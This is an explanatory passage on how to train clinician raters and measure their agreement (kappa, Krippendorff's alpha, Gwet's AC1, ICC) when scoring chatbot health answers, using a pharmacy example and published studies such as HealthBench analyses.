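In a larger study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six of the company's clinicians rate 90 conversations, 30 from each of three chatbots. Two were psychologists and four were counsellors or therapists, and they had 8 to 21 years of experience. After training and calibration, one psychologist and two of the counsellors or therapists independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from. They rated it on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot detected signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help. For each dimension they chose "best practice", "suboptimal" (flawed but unlikely to cause harm) or "high potential for harm", or marked that the dimension did not apply. A form with 30 specific items helped them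 decide.

After each set of 30 conversations, the researchers calculated agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and gave the clinicians general feedback. Alpha was 0.81 after the first set, 0.78 after two sets and 0.77 after all three. Because the later figures include the earlier conversations, agreement on the second and third sets alone was probably closer to 0.75.

This small fall could be *rater drift*, a gradual change in how raters apply a guide. It could also come from differences between the chatbots, since each set came from a different one, and in practice sessions the clinicians had agreed less about chatbots with longer, more complex replies. The fall is also well within the margin of error, since the 95% interval for the first set ran from 0.71 to 0.89. Bentley and colleagues note that they can't tell how much drift there would have been without the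 check-ins.

If all raters become more lenient together, measuring their agreement won't reveal the drift. To check for it, the pharmacy could mix a few answers from the first day into the last day's batch and compare each clinician's two scores for the same answer.

In the larger study, pairs of clinicians gave different ratings in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%, compared with 57% in the early trial. The most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", with 63 cases. Another 51 were between "best practice" and "suboptimal".

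Such extreme disagreements were common partly because the worst fault determined the rating. Failing to provide a specific 24-hour crisis service, for example, counted as potentially harmful. If two clinicians disagreed only about whether a suggested helpline met this requirement, one could rate the conversation "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". The clinicians disagreed 34% of the time in their ratings for guiding users to human help.

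The ratings also suggest that some clinicians needed more training than others. In 113 cases, two clinicians agreed and the third did not. The psychologist was the one who disagreed in only seven of these cases, compared with about 38 if all three had been equally likely to disagree. The counsellors and therapists may have understood the guide less consistently, although the majority wasn't necessarily right.

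It isn't clear how much of the improvement since the early trial came from training, because the researchers also changed the guide, the clinicians and the conversations. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later description of the test, says narrower questions and a step-by-step structure helped clinicians and LLM judges agree. All six clinicians worked for the same company, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that shared procedures and culture may have raised agreement. They don't know whether the results would hold without intensive training and feedback between sets.

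### Evidence on whether training works

Examiners who score practical exams in medicine and other health professions face a similar task. Thampy and colleagues found 20 studies of training for these examiners. Most of the studies used frame-of-reference methods, and results across the 20 were inconsistent.

Weitz and colleagues (2014) had 21 physicians score videos of 242 students carrying out a physical examination. Some of the physicians had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier, where they scored and discussed four recorded performances. The trained physicians were stricter than the untrained ones, but their scores were no closer to an expert panel's. Several other studies also found that training made examiners stricter.

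The pharmacy should train all its raters before any of them starts the main scoring, so that such a difference in severity doesn't affect its comparison of chatbots.

In the largest trial in the review, Yeates and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 171 examiners from 12 medical schools to training or no training. The trained group spent 35 minutes watching and discussing an excellent performance and a borderline one. Training had no effect on overall accuracy, but it made scores for a borderline performance more accurate and reduced variation among the examiners who differed most from the rest. The evidence for these two benefits is weaker because they were secondary results and the examiners scored only two test performances. They are still a reason for the pharmacy to include difficult cases in its practice set. If it plans to accept answers that score 4 or more, its clinicians should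 practise on answers that could be a 3 or a 4.

Watari and colleagues (2023) had more success with 36 physical therapists. Those who took part in two 90-minute online discussions scored more accurately than a control group immediately afterwards and a month later, though the training didn't help therapists who were already accurate. But more training isn't always better. Newble and colleagues (1980) compared two and a half hours of training with half an hour and with none, and found no significant improvement in agreement two months later.

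How organisers present the reference scores may also affect how raters use them. Edwards and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 examiners who had compared their own scores with an expert panel's. Some adjusted their standards, while others dismissed the panel's score, particularly when its reasons didn't convince them. Examiners engaged less with a performance if they already knew the panel's score. The pharmacy should therefore reveal each reference score, with the reasons for it, only after the clinicians have scored the answer themselves.

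Research on how managers rate employees is more encouraging. In a 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, Woehr and Huffcutt found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy more than other kinds of training did.

Training was less successful in an early experiment with language models. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021) tested three brief ways of training people to tell GPT-3's writing from human writing. Untrained people did no better than chance, and training raised accuracy to 55% at most. But identifying the writer is a different task from judging whether an answer is good.

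A controlled trial of training people to rate the quality of language-model answers is hard to find, though one may exist. In a simple version, all the clinicians would read the guide, and some would be randomly assigned to do a calibration round as well. Both groups would then score the same new answers, some with planted errors. The researchers would need to measure both how many of these errors each group caught and how well its members agreed, because training could raise agreement without helping raters catch more errors.

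## Measuring agreement between raters

Once its clinicians have scored the answers, the pharmacy can choose from many coefficients to measure how well the clinicians agree. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark warn that agreement in a single set of ratings can be classed as anything from "poor" to "almost perfect", depending on the coefficient. Researchers who want to defend their rating procedure could pick the one that makes agreement look highest.

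### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of answers on which two raters match. Suppose a family doctor and a pharmacist each mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe. They agree that 48 are safe and 47 are unsafe, and they differ on the other 5, so their percent agreement is 95%.

They would have matched on some answers even if they had marked them at random. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

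κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater kept the same overall rates of "safe" and "unsafe" marks but assigned them independently of the other rater. If the doctor marks 50 answers as unsafe and the pharmacist marks 49, they would both choose "unsafe" by chance on 0.50 × 0.49 = 24.5% of answers and "safe" on 0.50 × 0.51 = 25.5%. That makes *p*ₑ 0.50 and kappa (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90. A negative kappa means the raters match less often than they would by chance.

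### Ordered options and more than two raters

Cohen's kappa counts every mismatch equally, so scores of 5 and 4 are as bad as scores of 5 and 1. That suits options without an order, such as types of error. For ordered options, researchers can use *weighted kappa*, which gives larger gaps a larger penalty:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the two scores. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so a two-step gap carries four times the penalty of a one-step gap.

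The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed diagnoses by two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans. Each used the records of 149 Winnipeg patients to judge whether multiple sclerosis was certain, probable, possible or doubtful. They chose the same class for 64 patients, or 43%. Kappa for the published table is 0.21 without weights, 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights. The weighted figures are higher because 64 of the 85 disagreements were between neighbouring classes. Whether those disagreements should carry only a small penalty is a medical question. If doctors treated "certain" and "probable" cases differently, the unweighted figure might be the most useful.

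*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more raters. Banerjee and colleagues trace it to 1971 and weighted kappa to 1968 in *Beyond kappa* (1999). Researchers calculate the share of rater pairs who chose the same option for each answer, then average those shares over all answers to get *p*ₒ. To get *p*ₑ, they square each option's share of all ratings and add the squares.

Suppose the pharmacy's three clinicians mark 40 answers. All three mark 30 as safe and 4 as unsafe, and the other 6 each get two "safe" marks and one "unsafe". On those 6, one of the three pairs of clinicians agrees, so *p*ₒ is (34 + 6 × ⅓) / 40 = 0.90. Of the 120 marks, 85% are "safe", so *p*ₑ is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and kappa is 0.61. Fleiss' kappa doesn't require the same people to rate every answer, but its standard form requires the same number of raters for each answer.

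*Krippendorff's alpha* is more flexible. It compares the average disagreement between marks for the same answer, *D*ₒ, with the average disagreement between any two marks in the whole study, *D*ₑ:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

In the pharmacy's example, *D*ₒ is 0.10 and *D*ₑ is 0.257, so alpha is also 0.61. Researchers can define disagreement to suit unordered, ordered or numerical data. They can also calculate alpha when raters skip answers, so it is a good choice when each rater scores only part of the set.

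### When nearly every answer is safe

Now suppose the family doctor and the pharmacist mark 100 answers from a better chatbot. They again differ on 5, but they agree that 94 are safe and only 1 is unsafe. The doctor alone marks 3 as unsafe, and the pharmacist alone marks 2. The doctor calls 96% of the answers safe and the pharmacist 97%, so they would agree on 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.03 = 93.24% by chance. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324), or 0.26.

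| | First chatbot | Better chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters mark "safe" | 48 | 94 |
| Both raters mark "unsafe" | 47 | 1 |
| Raters differ | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Statisticians call this the *kappa paradox*, but the low kappa isn't necessarily misleading. Six of the better chatbot's answers were called unsafe by at least one rater, and the raters agreed on only one of the six. If the pharmacy wants to catch unsafe answers, that disagreement matters more than the 95% agreement.

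In a more extreme, real case, two vascular surgeons rated 110 chatbot answers to questions about vascular disease and surgery (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*). The surgeons gave each answer a risk flag of 0 (none), 1 (low to moderate) or 2 (high). Their flags matched on 98.2% of the answers, but weighted kappa was only 0.491, with a 95% interval from about zero to 1.

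These figures fit a table in which both surgeons gave 107 answers a 0 and one answer a 1, and each surgeon gave a 1 to one other answer that their colleague gave a 0. Kappa then depends almost entirely on the three answers that at least one surgeon gave a 1. If both surgeons had given a 1 to one of the two answers they disagreed on, kappa would have been 0.80. If one surgeon had given a 0 to the answer that both gave a 1, kappa would have been −0.01.

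An anaesthetist later rated 25 of the answers and matched the final scores on 24 of them (96.0%). Agreement was slightly lower than between the surgeons, but kappa was higher, at 0.648, and its interval again ran from 0 to 1. Zhong and colleagues sensibly conclude that scores this lopsided can't establish whether the answers were safe.

*Gwet's AC1* is much less sensitive to lopsided data. Its formula is the same as kappa's except for the chance term, which for *q* options is:

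*p*ₑ = Σ *π*ₖ(1 − *π*ₖ) / (*q* − 1)

Here *π*ₖ is the average share of marks that the raters give to option *k*. For the better chatbot, 3.5% of the marks are "unsafe", so *p*ₑ = 2 × 0.035 × 0.965 = 0.068, and AC1 is 0.95. AC1 is based on the idea that raters guess only occasionally, so few of their matches on an easy set are due to luck. A weighted version, *AC2*, gives partial credit for near matches on ordered options.

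In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) used AC2 to measure agreement between people's ratings on a 1-to-5 scale and reported values from 0.52 to 0.87. Kappa might have been lower, because people gave the paper's proposed system average scores between 4.35 and 4.74, near the top of the scale.

AC1 has the opposite weakness to kappa, because it can be high (0.95 here) even when the raters disagree about most of the possibly unsafe answers. The pharmacy can also calculate agreement on "unsafe" separately, as twice the number of answers both raters marked "unsafe", divided by the total number of "unsafe" marks from both raters. For the better chatbot this is 2 / 7, or 0.29. This figure is also very uncertain because there are only seven such marks, so the pharmacy would need to find more answers that might be unsafe.

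### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, researchers usually report the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the quality of the answer, the leniency of the rater and a remainder. The remainder includes random error and any special liking or dislike a rater has for a particular answer. If *A*, *R* and *E* are the variances due to answers, raters' leniency and the remainder, the main forms are:

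| | One rater | Mean of *k* raters |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute agreement | *A* / (*A* + *R* + *E*) | *A* / (*A* + (*R* + *E*) / *k*) |
| Consistency | *A* / (*A* + *E*) | *A* / (*A* + *E* / *k*) |

In the earlier example, three clinicians scored three answers 5, 4, 3, then 4, 3, 2, then 3, 2, 1, so *A* and *R* are both 1 and *E* is 0. The consistency ICC is 1, because all three clinicians put the answers in the same order with the same gaps. The agreement ICC is 0.5 for one clinician and 0.75 for the mean of three. If the pharmacy only wants to rank answers that all three have scored, the consistency ICC is enough. If it accepts answers that score 4 or more, it needs the agreement ICC.

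*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both the consistency and agreement forms of the coefficient. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, some raters are systematically more severe than others.

In a common shorthand, ICC(2,1) is the agreement form for one rater and ICC(2,*k*) is the one for the mean of *k* raters. ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,*k*) are the corresponding consistency forms. ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,*k*) are for studies in which every answer has a different set of raters, which makes it impossible to separate leniency from other error. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms.

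Some of the ten differ only in whether the raters are a sample from a larger group or the only raters of interest. Koo and Li accept both options and note that the calculation is the same, so the choice affects only which raters the result applies to. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat their raters as the only ones of interest. That seems right for chatbot studies, since readers usually want to know how other clinicians would score the answers.

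The form of the intraclass correlation (ICC) also has to fit how a study assigns its raters. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had four people rate 60 model-written interpretations of interview excerpts, with three of the four rating each one. They reported ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,*k*), which exclude differences in leniency between raters. But a lenient rater who scores only 45 of the 60 interpretations raises the averages of those 45 and not the others, so leniency affects how the interpretations rank. If the four raters differed in leniency, the published figures are probably too high.

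The table below summarises which data each coefficient suits.

| Coefficient | Scores | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any set of options | Two, or the average over pairs |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered options | The same two |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered options | The same two |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered options | Three or more, with the same number per answer |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Unordered, ordered or numerical | Two or more, with gaps allowed |
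| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Unordered (AC1) or ordered (AC2), including lopsided data | Two or more |
| ICC | Numerical | Two or more |

Using an ICC for scores from 1 to 5 assumes that the steps between scores are equal, as averaging does. Weighted kappa involves a similar assumption, because its weights specify how far apart the options are.

### One rater or the average of five

In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians rated 252 chatbot answers about diabetic kidney disease. The same empathy ratings gave an ICC of 0.552 for one rater and 0.860 for the mean of all five.

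The second follows from the first. If the total variance of one rater's scores is 1, then 0.552 comes from differences between answers and 0.448 from the raters. Averaging five raters leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by five, which gives 0.0896. The ICC of the mean is therefore 0.552 / (0.552 + 0.0896), or 0.860. The general rule is the *Spearman-Brown formula*:

ICC for the mean of *k* raters = *k* × ICC₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC₁)

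Here ICC₁ is the ICC for one rater. With five raters, the formula gives 5 × 0.552 / (1 + 4 × 0.552) = 2.76 / 3.208, which is again 0.860.

The higher figure is the reliability of the mean rating from five similar clinicians. Yu and colleagues compared chatbots using such means, so it is the right figure for their results. A hospital that plans to have a single nurse check new answers for empathy needs the lower figure. The formula can also be used to plan how many raters a study needs. Starting from 0.552, it would need four to reach a reliability of at least 0.80 and eight to reach 0.90.

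A high intraclass correlation (ICC) for the mean rating doesn't show that individual raters agreed. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, one group of 265 people judged the accuracy of the same six items. The ICC was only 0.31 for a single rater but 0.99 for the group's average. As long as the single-rater ICC is above zero, adding enough similar raters will bring the ICC for the mean as close to 1 as researchers want.

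### How the range of answers changes the ICC

Two groups of raters can disagree by similar amounts and still have very different ICCs. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four physics instructors score ten students' handwritten answers to an exam problem. The ICC was 0.92 for the seven students with very high or very low scores and 0.28 for the three in the middle. Tang and colleagues conclude that partly correct answers are harder to score consistently.

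The published scores suggest that this is only a small part of the explanation. When the four instructors scored the same student, the standard deviation of their scores was about 1.7 points for the clear cases and 2.1 for the middling ones. The students' average scores varied much more among the clear cases (4.75 to 18) than among the middling ones (11.5 to 14.25).

The ICC for the clear cases would still have been about 0.89 if the instructors had disagreed about them as much as they did about the middling ones. The ICC for the middling cases would have risen only to about 0.37 if disagreement had been as low as it was for the clear ones.

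The instructors also differed in severity. On the three middling answers, one instructor averaged 14.7 points and another 10.7. The consistency ICC for these answers is 0.54, about twice the agreement figure, but an estimate from three students is very imprecise. Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied subjects and at least three raters, and list a lack of variety among subjects as one cause of a low ICC.

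In a second round, the instructors used a more detailed, checklist-style guide, and the ICC for middling answers was 0.89. The new guide may have helped, but the answers came from ten other students, whose middling scores may have been more spread out.

The pharmacy could raise its ICC by adding a few terrible answers to the set, even if its clinicians scored no more carefully. It should therefore also report a measure in points, such as the average difference between two clinicians' scores for the same answer.

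### Why a t-test does not measure agreement

Some researchers compare two raters' scores with a paired t-test and treat a non-significant result as evidence that the raters agree. Koo and Li consider this method unsuitable for assessing reliability.

In the physics scores, for example, two of the instructors both averaged exactly 14 points, so a t-test gives *t* = 0 and *p* = 1, the best possible result. But they gave different scores to five of the ten students, by as much as 3 points. The test only compares averages, and the positive and negative differences cancelled out.

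The t-test can also find a significant difference between raters who agree well. Suppose the family doctor and the hospital doctor give the same score to 34 of 40 answers, and the family doctor scores the other six one point higher. They match on 85% of the answers, but the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01. With fewer answers, the difference would probably not be significant, so a study could appear to show agreement only because it collected less data.

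A t-test can check whether one rater is more severe than another. Landis and Koch treat that as a separate question from whether raters agree about each case.

A correlation has a different flaw, because it ignores consistent differences between raters. If the pharmacist always scores two points below the family doctor, their scores still correlate perfectly. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores relied on correlations without calculating an ICC.

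The p-value that software prints next to a kappa or ICC usually tests whether the true coefficient is zero, and doesn't measure the strength of agreement. In the kidney study, every p-value was below 0.001, although the coefficients ranged from 0.552 to 0.967. If two raters marked 252 answers and each called half of them unsafe, even a kappa of 0.13 would be significantly above zero.

### Low agreement with stable averages

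A study can sometimes compare models reliably even when its raters often disagree about individual answers. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had 60 crowd workers score the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 7. Each of the 100 articles had five summaries, one from each of four computer systems and a reference summary. The researchers divided the articles into 20 blocks of five, and a different group of three workers scored all the summaries in each block.

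Agreement on individual summaries was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22. The researchers randomly split the scores into two halves that shared no raters or articles, averaged each system's scores within each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the average correlation, known as *split-half reliability*, was 0.96.

The two results are compatible because each half has about 150 scores per system, and much of the disagreement between raters averages out over that many scores from about 30 people. A researcher could use the averages to find which system wrote the most coherent summaries, but one worker's scores are too unreliable to identify which summaries are incoherent.

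Even with a split-half reliability of 0.96, some comparisons between systems remain uncertain. Average coherence scores ranged from 3.52 to 5.25, and across a range that wide, the two halves can correlate strongly even if they order systems with similar scores differently. The reference summaries averaged 4.33 and one of the systems averaged 4.17, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When other workers ranked the summaries instead of scoring them, that system did slightly better than the reference.

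Stable averages also require enough raters. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good and each summary had three scores. When the same three people scored everything, t-tests that ignored who gave each score found a significant difference about 40% of the time, instead of the expected 5%.

Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed number of scores, researchers can compare systems more reliably if only one person scores each summary, because the study can then cover more articles. But researchers can't measure agreement if no two people score the same text. A reasonable compromise for a large study is to have several raters score a random subset and one rater score each of the remaining answers.

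### Where the customary thresholds come from

Many papers describe a kappa above 0.60 as "substantial" agreement. The label comes from Landis and Koch, who proposed the following scale:

| Label | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 to 0.20 |
| Poor | Below 0 |

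They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, diagnoses of multiple sclerosis. Even in that example, the label depends on the weights. The Winnipeg neurologists' agreement is "fair" without weights and "moderate" with quadratic weights. In the pharmacy example, 95% agreement counts as "almost perfect" for one chatbot and "fair" for the other.

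Many researchers cite Koo and Li when interpreting the ICC. Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They cite a textbook by Portney and Watkins for these limits, but warn that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. They also advise readers to apply the labels to the whole confidence interval. In the kidney study, the interval for empathy was 0.496–0.608 for one rater and 0.831–0.886 for the mean of five. By this rule, the same ratings have "poor to moderate" reliability for a single rater and "good" reliability when averaged across five.

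These limits are conventions because nobody derived them from the consequences of disagreement. The statistics page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment. A kappa of 0.6 might be enough to compare two chatbots over hundreds of answers, but it would be worrying if one clinician decided whether each answer was safe to send to a patient.

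The pharmacy could base its agreement requirement on the decision it has to make. If it accepts answers that score 4 or more, it can count how often one clinician would accept an answer that another would reject. Its managers could then decide how many such disagreements to tolerate, which is easier than deciding whether an ICC of 0.7 is high enough.

### What to report

A report should name the coefficient and its exact form, including the weights for weighted kappa. For an ICC, Koo and Li ask for the software, the statistical model, whether the figure is for one rater or the mean of several, whether it measures agreement or consistency, and the 95% confidence interval. In the palliative care review, none of the studies that used an ICC stated which version it was.

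The pharmacy might write: "The ICC for accuracy was 0.62 for a single rater (95% interval 0.46 to 0.75; two-way random effects, absolute agreement; three clinicians, forty answers)." It should also name the software and say that the clinicians gave these scores before discussing them. Zhong and colleagues calculated agreement before adjudication and published both surgeons' scores along with the final ones.

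For safe/unsafe marks, a small table can show how many answers each pair of raters marked the same way and how many they marked differently. Readers can use it to calculate any agreement coefficient for categories, and to see whether a low kappa comes from widespread disagreement or from two or three rare cases.

For numerical scores, publishing the full list is even better, because readers can use it to find problems that they could not find from the coefficient alone. Tang and colleagues, for example, describe their ICCs as the reliability of the average across raters, but their published scores reproduce the overall figure of 0.88 only with the formula for a single rater. The formula for the average of the four instructors gives 0.97. The list also includes a score of 20 for one student, although the maximum was 18 (six skills worth up to 3 points each). Correcting the 20 to 18 would change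 the ICC only from 0.88 to 0.89.

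## Why raters disagree

An agreement coefficient measures how much raters disagree but doesn't identify the cause. The pharmacy needs to know the cause to choose the right remedy, such as rewriting the guide if it is unclear or letting raters rest if they are tired.

### Four sources of disagreement

Carelessness leads raters to give scores they wouldn't stand by. For example, late in the afternoon, a hospital doctor skims an answer about warfarin and misses a sentence that recommends twice the safe dose of paracetamol. She gives the answer a 5 for accuracy, but would have given it a 3 if she had rated it the next morning.

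When a rating guide is unclear, even careful raters apply different rules. The pharmacy's checklist asks whether an answer warns that regular use of paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Talk to your pharmacist before taking paracetamol for more than a few days." The family doctor marks "yes" because the patient will hear about the interaction in time, but the pharmacist marks "no" because the answer never mentions it.

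Raters sometimes disagree because the case lacks information. Another chatbot tells the patient to take two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day for two days. That is the usual maximum for an adult, but people who weigh under 50 kg or have liver disease may need less, and the patient didn't mention their weight or any liver disease. The family doctor assumes a typical adult and gives the dose a 5. The hospital doctor, whose patients are often frail, gives it a 3.

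Raters can also disagree because their judgement or values differ, even when they have the same facts and read the guide in the same way. Suppose the pharmacy adds an item on helpfulness, and a chatbot tells the patient to phone the clinic before taking even one paracetamol tablet. The hospital doctor welcomes the caution, but the family doctor thinks it will leave people in pain or send them back to the ibuprofen in the cupboard. They disagree about how much inconvenience a small reduction in risk is worth, and they can't settle that by checking a reference book.

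*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, describes a similar list of causes from Sandri and colleagues: sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity.

The three clinicians' original split over the warfarin answer (5, 5 and 3) doesn't fit any of these categories well. The two doctors who gave it a 5 didn't know that warfarin interacts with paracetamol, so they would have given the same score the next day. Such a split can look like a difference of judgement until somebody shows the doctors the evidence.

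### Telling the sources apart

The scores alone rarely reveal the source, but the pharmacy can run some simple tests:

| Source | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Give raters the same answer again a week later. | Raters change their own scores. |
| Unclear guide | Rewrite the instruction and score new answers. | Similar splits become rarer. |
| Missing information | Add the missing detail to the patient's question. | The scores move together. |
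| Lack of knowledge | Show raters a reliable reference. | Some raters correct their scores. |
| Different judgement or values | Run all the tests above. | Raters repeat their own scores and the gap remains. |

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, recommend checking whether each rater's own ratings are consistent, instead of removing raters who often disagree with the others. That catches careless raters without excluding people who hold a minority view. Another option is to include a few answers whose correct rating is obvious to any attentive rater.

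Revising the rating instructions before the main round makes unclear instructions a less likely cause of the remaining disagreement, but doesn't rule them out. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers revised their instructions after a pilot with about 50 texts, and five people then labelled each text. All five chose different labels only about 1% of the time. The researchers took this as evidence that unclear instructions weren't the main problem, but it is weak evidence, because an unclear instruction usually has two plausible readings and would typically split five people three to two.

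Asking raters for their reasons helps, but people can't always report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer the reasons from the labels. They used 350 chatbot conversations, each labelled safe or unsafe by the same 123 people. For each person, they trained a simple model to find which features of a conversation were associated with an "unsafe" label, then compared that model with one trained on safety experts' labels.

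Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions or better training could fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the instructions didn't clearly cover. Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and raters with a college education tended to call this unsafe, while those with less education called it safe. The inferred rules are only guesses about why people chose their labels, and Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that education caused the difference.

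An unclear guide and a difference in values can be hard to separate as causes of disagreement. To clarify whether changing the subject is a safe enough response to a harmful remark, somebody has to decide how firmly a chatbot should respond. Raters who disagree with that decision may follow the new guide anyway, and their scores will then match even though their opinions still differ.

### Physicians' disagreements on HealthBench

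The largest medical study of why raters disagree uses HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with a list of criteria for each. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians marked an answer as "met" or "not met" on one of 34 criteria that several physicians had validated. The judgements covered 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, and 94% of these pairs had exactly two raters. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time.

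The researchers counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and used a mixed model to divide the variance in these marks into three parts:

| Part | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| How lenient each physician was overall | 2.4% |
| How easy each criterion was to meet | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the last part ("everything else", 81.8%) to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to chance variation in their judgement. But the model has no term for the answer itself, so this part also includes differences in quality that the physicians agreed on. If one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians may both mark the first "met" and the second "not met", and their marks add to the 81.8% even though they agree completely.

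The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the 81.8% is disagreement. Two physicians who judged the same case gave different marks about 22% of the time. Because the marks are yes/no, the variance within cases is half that rate, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. Once differences in physicians' leniency are subtracted, disagreement about particular cases makes up a little under 60% of the total variance. Differences between answers that physicians agreed on make up a little under a quarter.

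The 2.4% means that few physicians were much more lenient than others overall, but who rates an answer could still matter. Suppose two physicians each mark 77 of the same 100 cases as "met". If one is strict about emergency advice and the other about unclear explanations, they could disagree on as many as 46 cases even though they are equally lenient overall. Removing the marks of the seven physicians with the most unusual patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

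Little else predicted disagreement. The amount of disagreement didn't differ significantly between any two medical specialties. Physicians didn't disagree less in what seemed to be their own specialty, though the researchers had to infer specialties from the cases each physician had received. Criteria that called for a value judgement caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones. A model based on features such as the length of the answer predicted disagreement only slightly better than guessing, and models based on the meaning of the text did no better.

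Physicians disagreed most about middling answers. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of "met" marks, and found that disagreement rose and then fell as quality increased. Disagreement was 38.5% in the lowest band, where fewer than half of the marks were "met", and 1.9% where more than 94% were. The lowest band mixes bad answers with middling ones, so these figures show agreement on good answers more clearly than on bad ones. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because when two physicians disagree about a case, its share of "met" marks is always 50%. When the researchers corrected for most of this effect, quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

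### Missing information and uncertain medicine

For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had labelled the conversation by the kind of uncertainty it involved. Some conversations lacked context or had ambiguous wording, which more information could resolve. In others, only the medicine was uncertain.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
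| Only in the medicine | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed 28% of the time when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and 13.2% of the time when there was no uncertainty, an odds ratio of 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06). When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds ratio was 1.01, meaning the odds of disagreement were almost the same as when there was no uncertainty. This may be because a criterion can require an answer to admit uncertainty, and physicians can agree that it does even when they don't know which treatment is best.

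The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, despite the ratio of 2.55. Physicians disagree on 28 out of 100 cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, but the label doesn't show which 28, and they still disagree on 13 out of 100 other cases. The label also applies to a whole conversation, while physicians disagree about a single criterion. If the warfarin patient doesn't mention her weight, that matters for a criterion about the dose of paracetamol but not for one about ibuprofen.

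A remedy can have a large effect even when the factor it addresses explains a small share of the variance. If the disagreement rate in the 3,420 cases fell from 28.0% to 13.2%, the total of roughly 1,640 disagreements would fall by about 500, or almost a third. This assumes that the gaps in the conversations caused the extra disagreement. The gaps can't always be filled, because details were left out of some HealthBench conversations on purpose to test whether the chatbot asks for them.

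The remaining disagreement may arise because a physician has a consistent view about one kind of case, such as when a headache needs urgent care, or because a physician misread an answer. Researchers could separate these causes by having physicians judge the same cases twice, but nobody did so for HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians who judge chatbot answers are anywhere near as inconsistent, much of their disagreement is noise that a better guide or fuller question would not remove.

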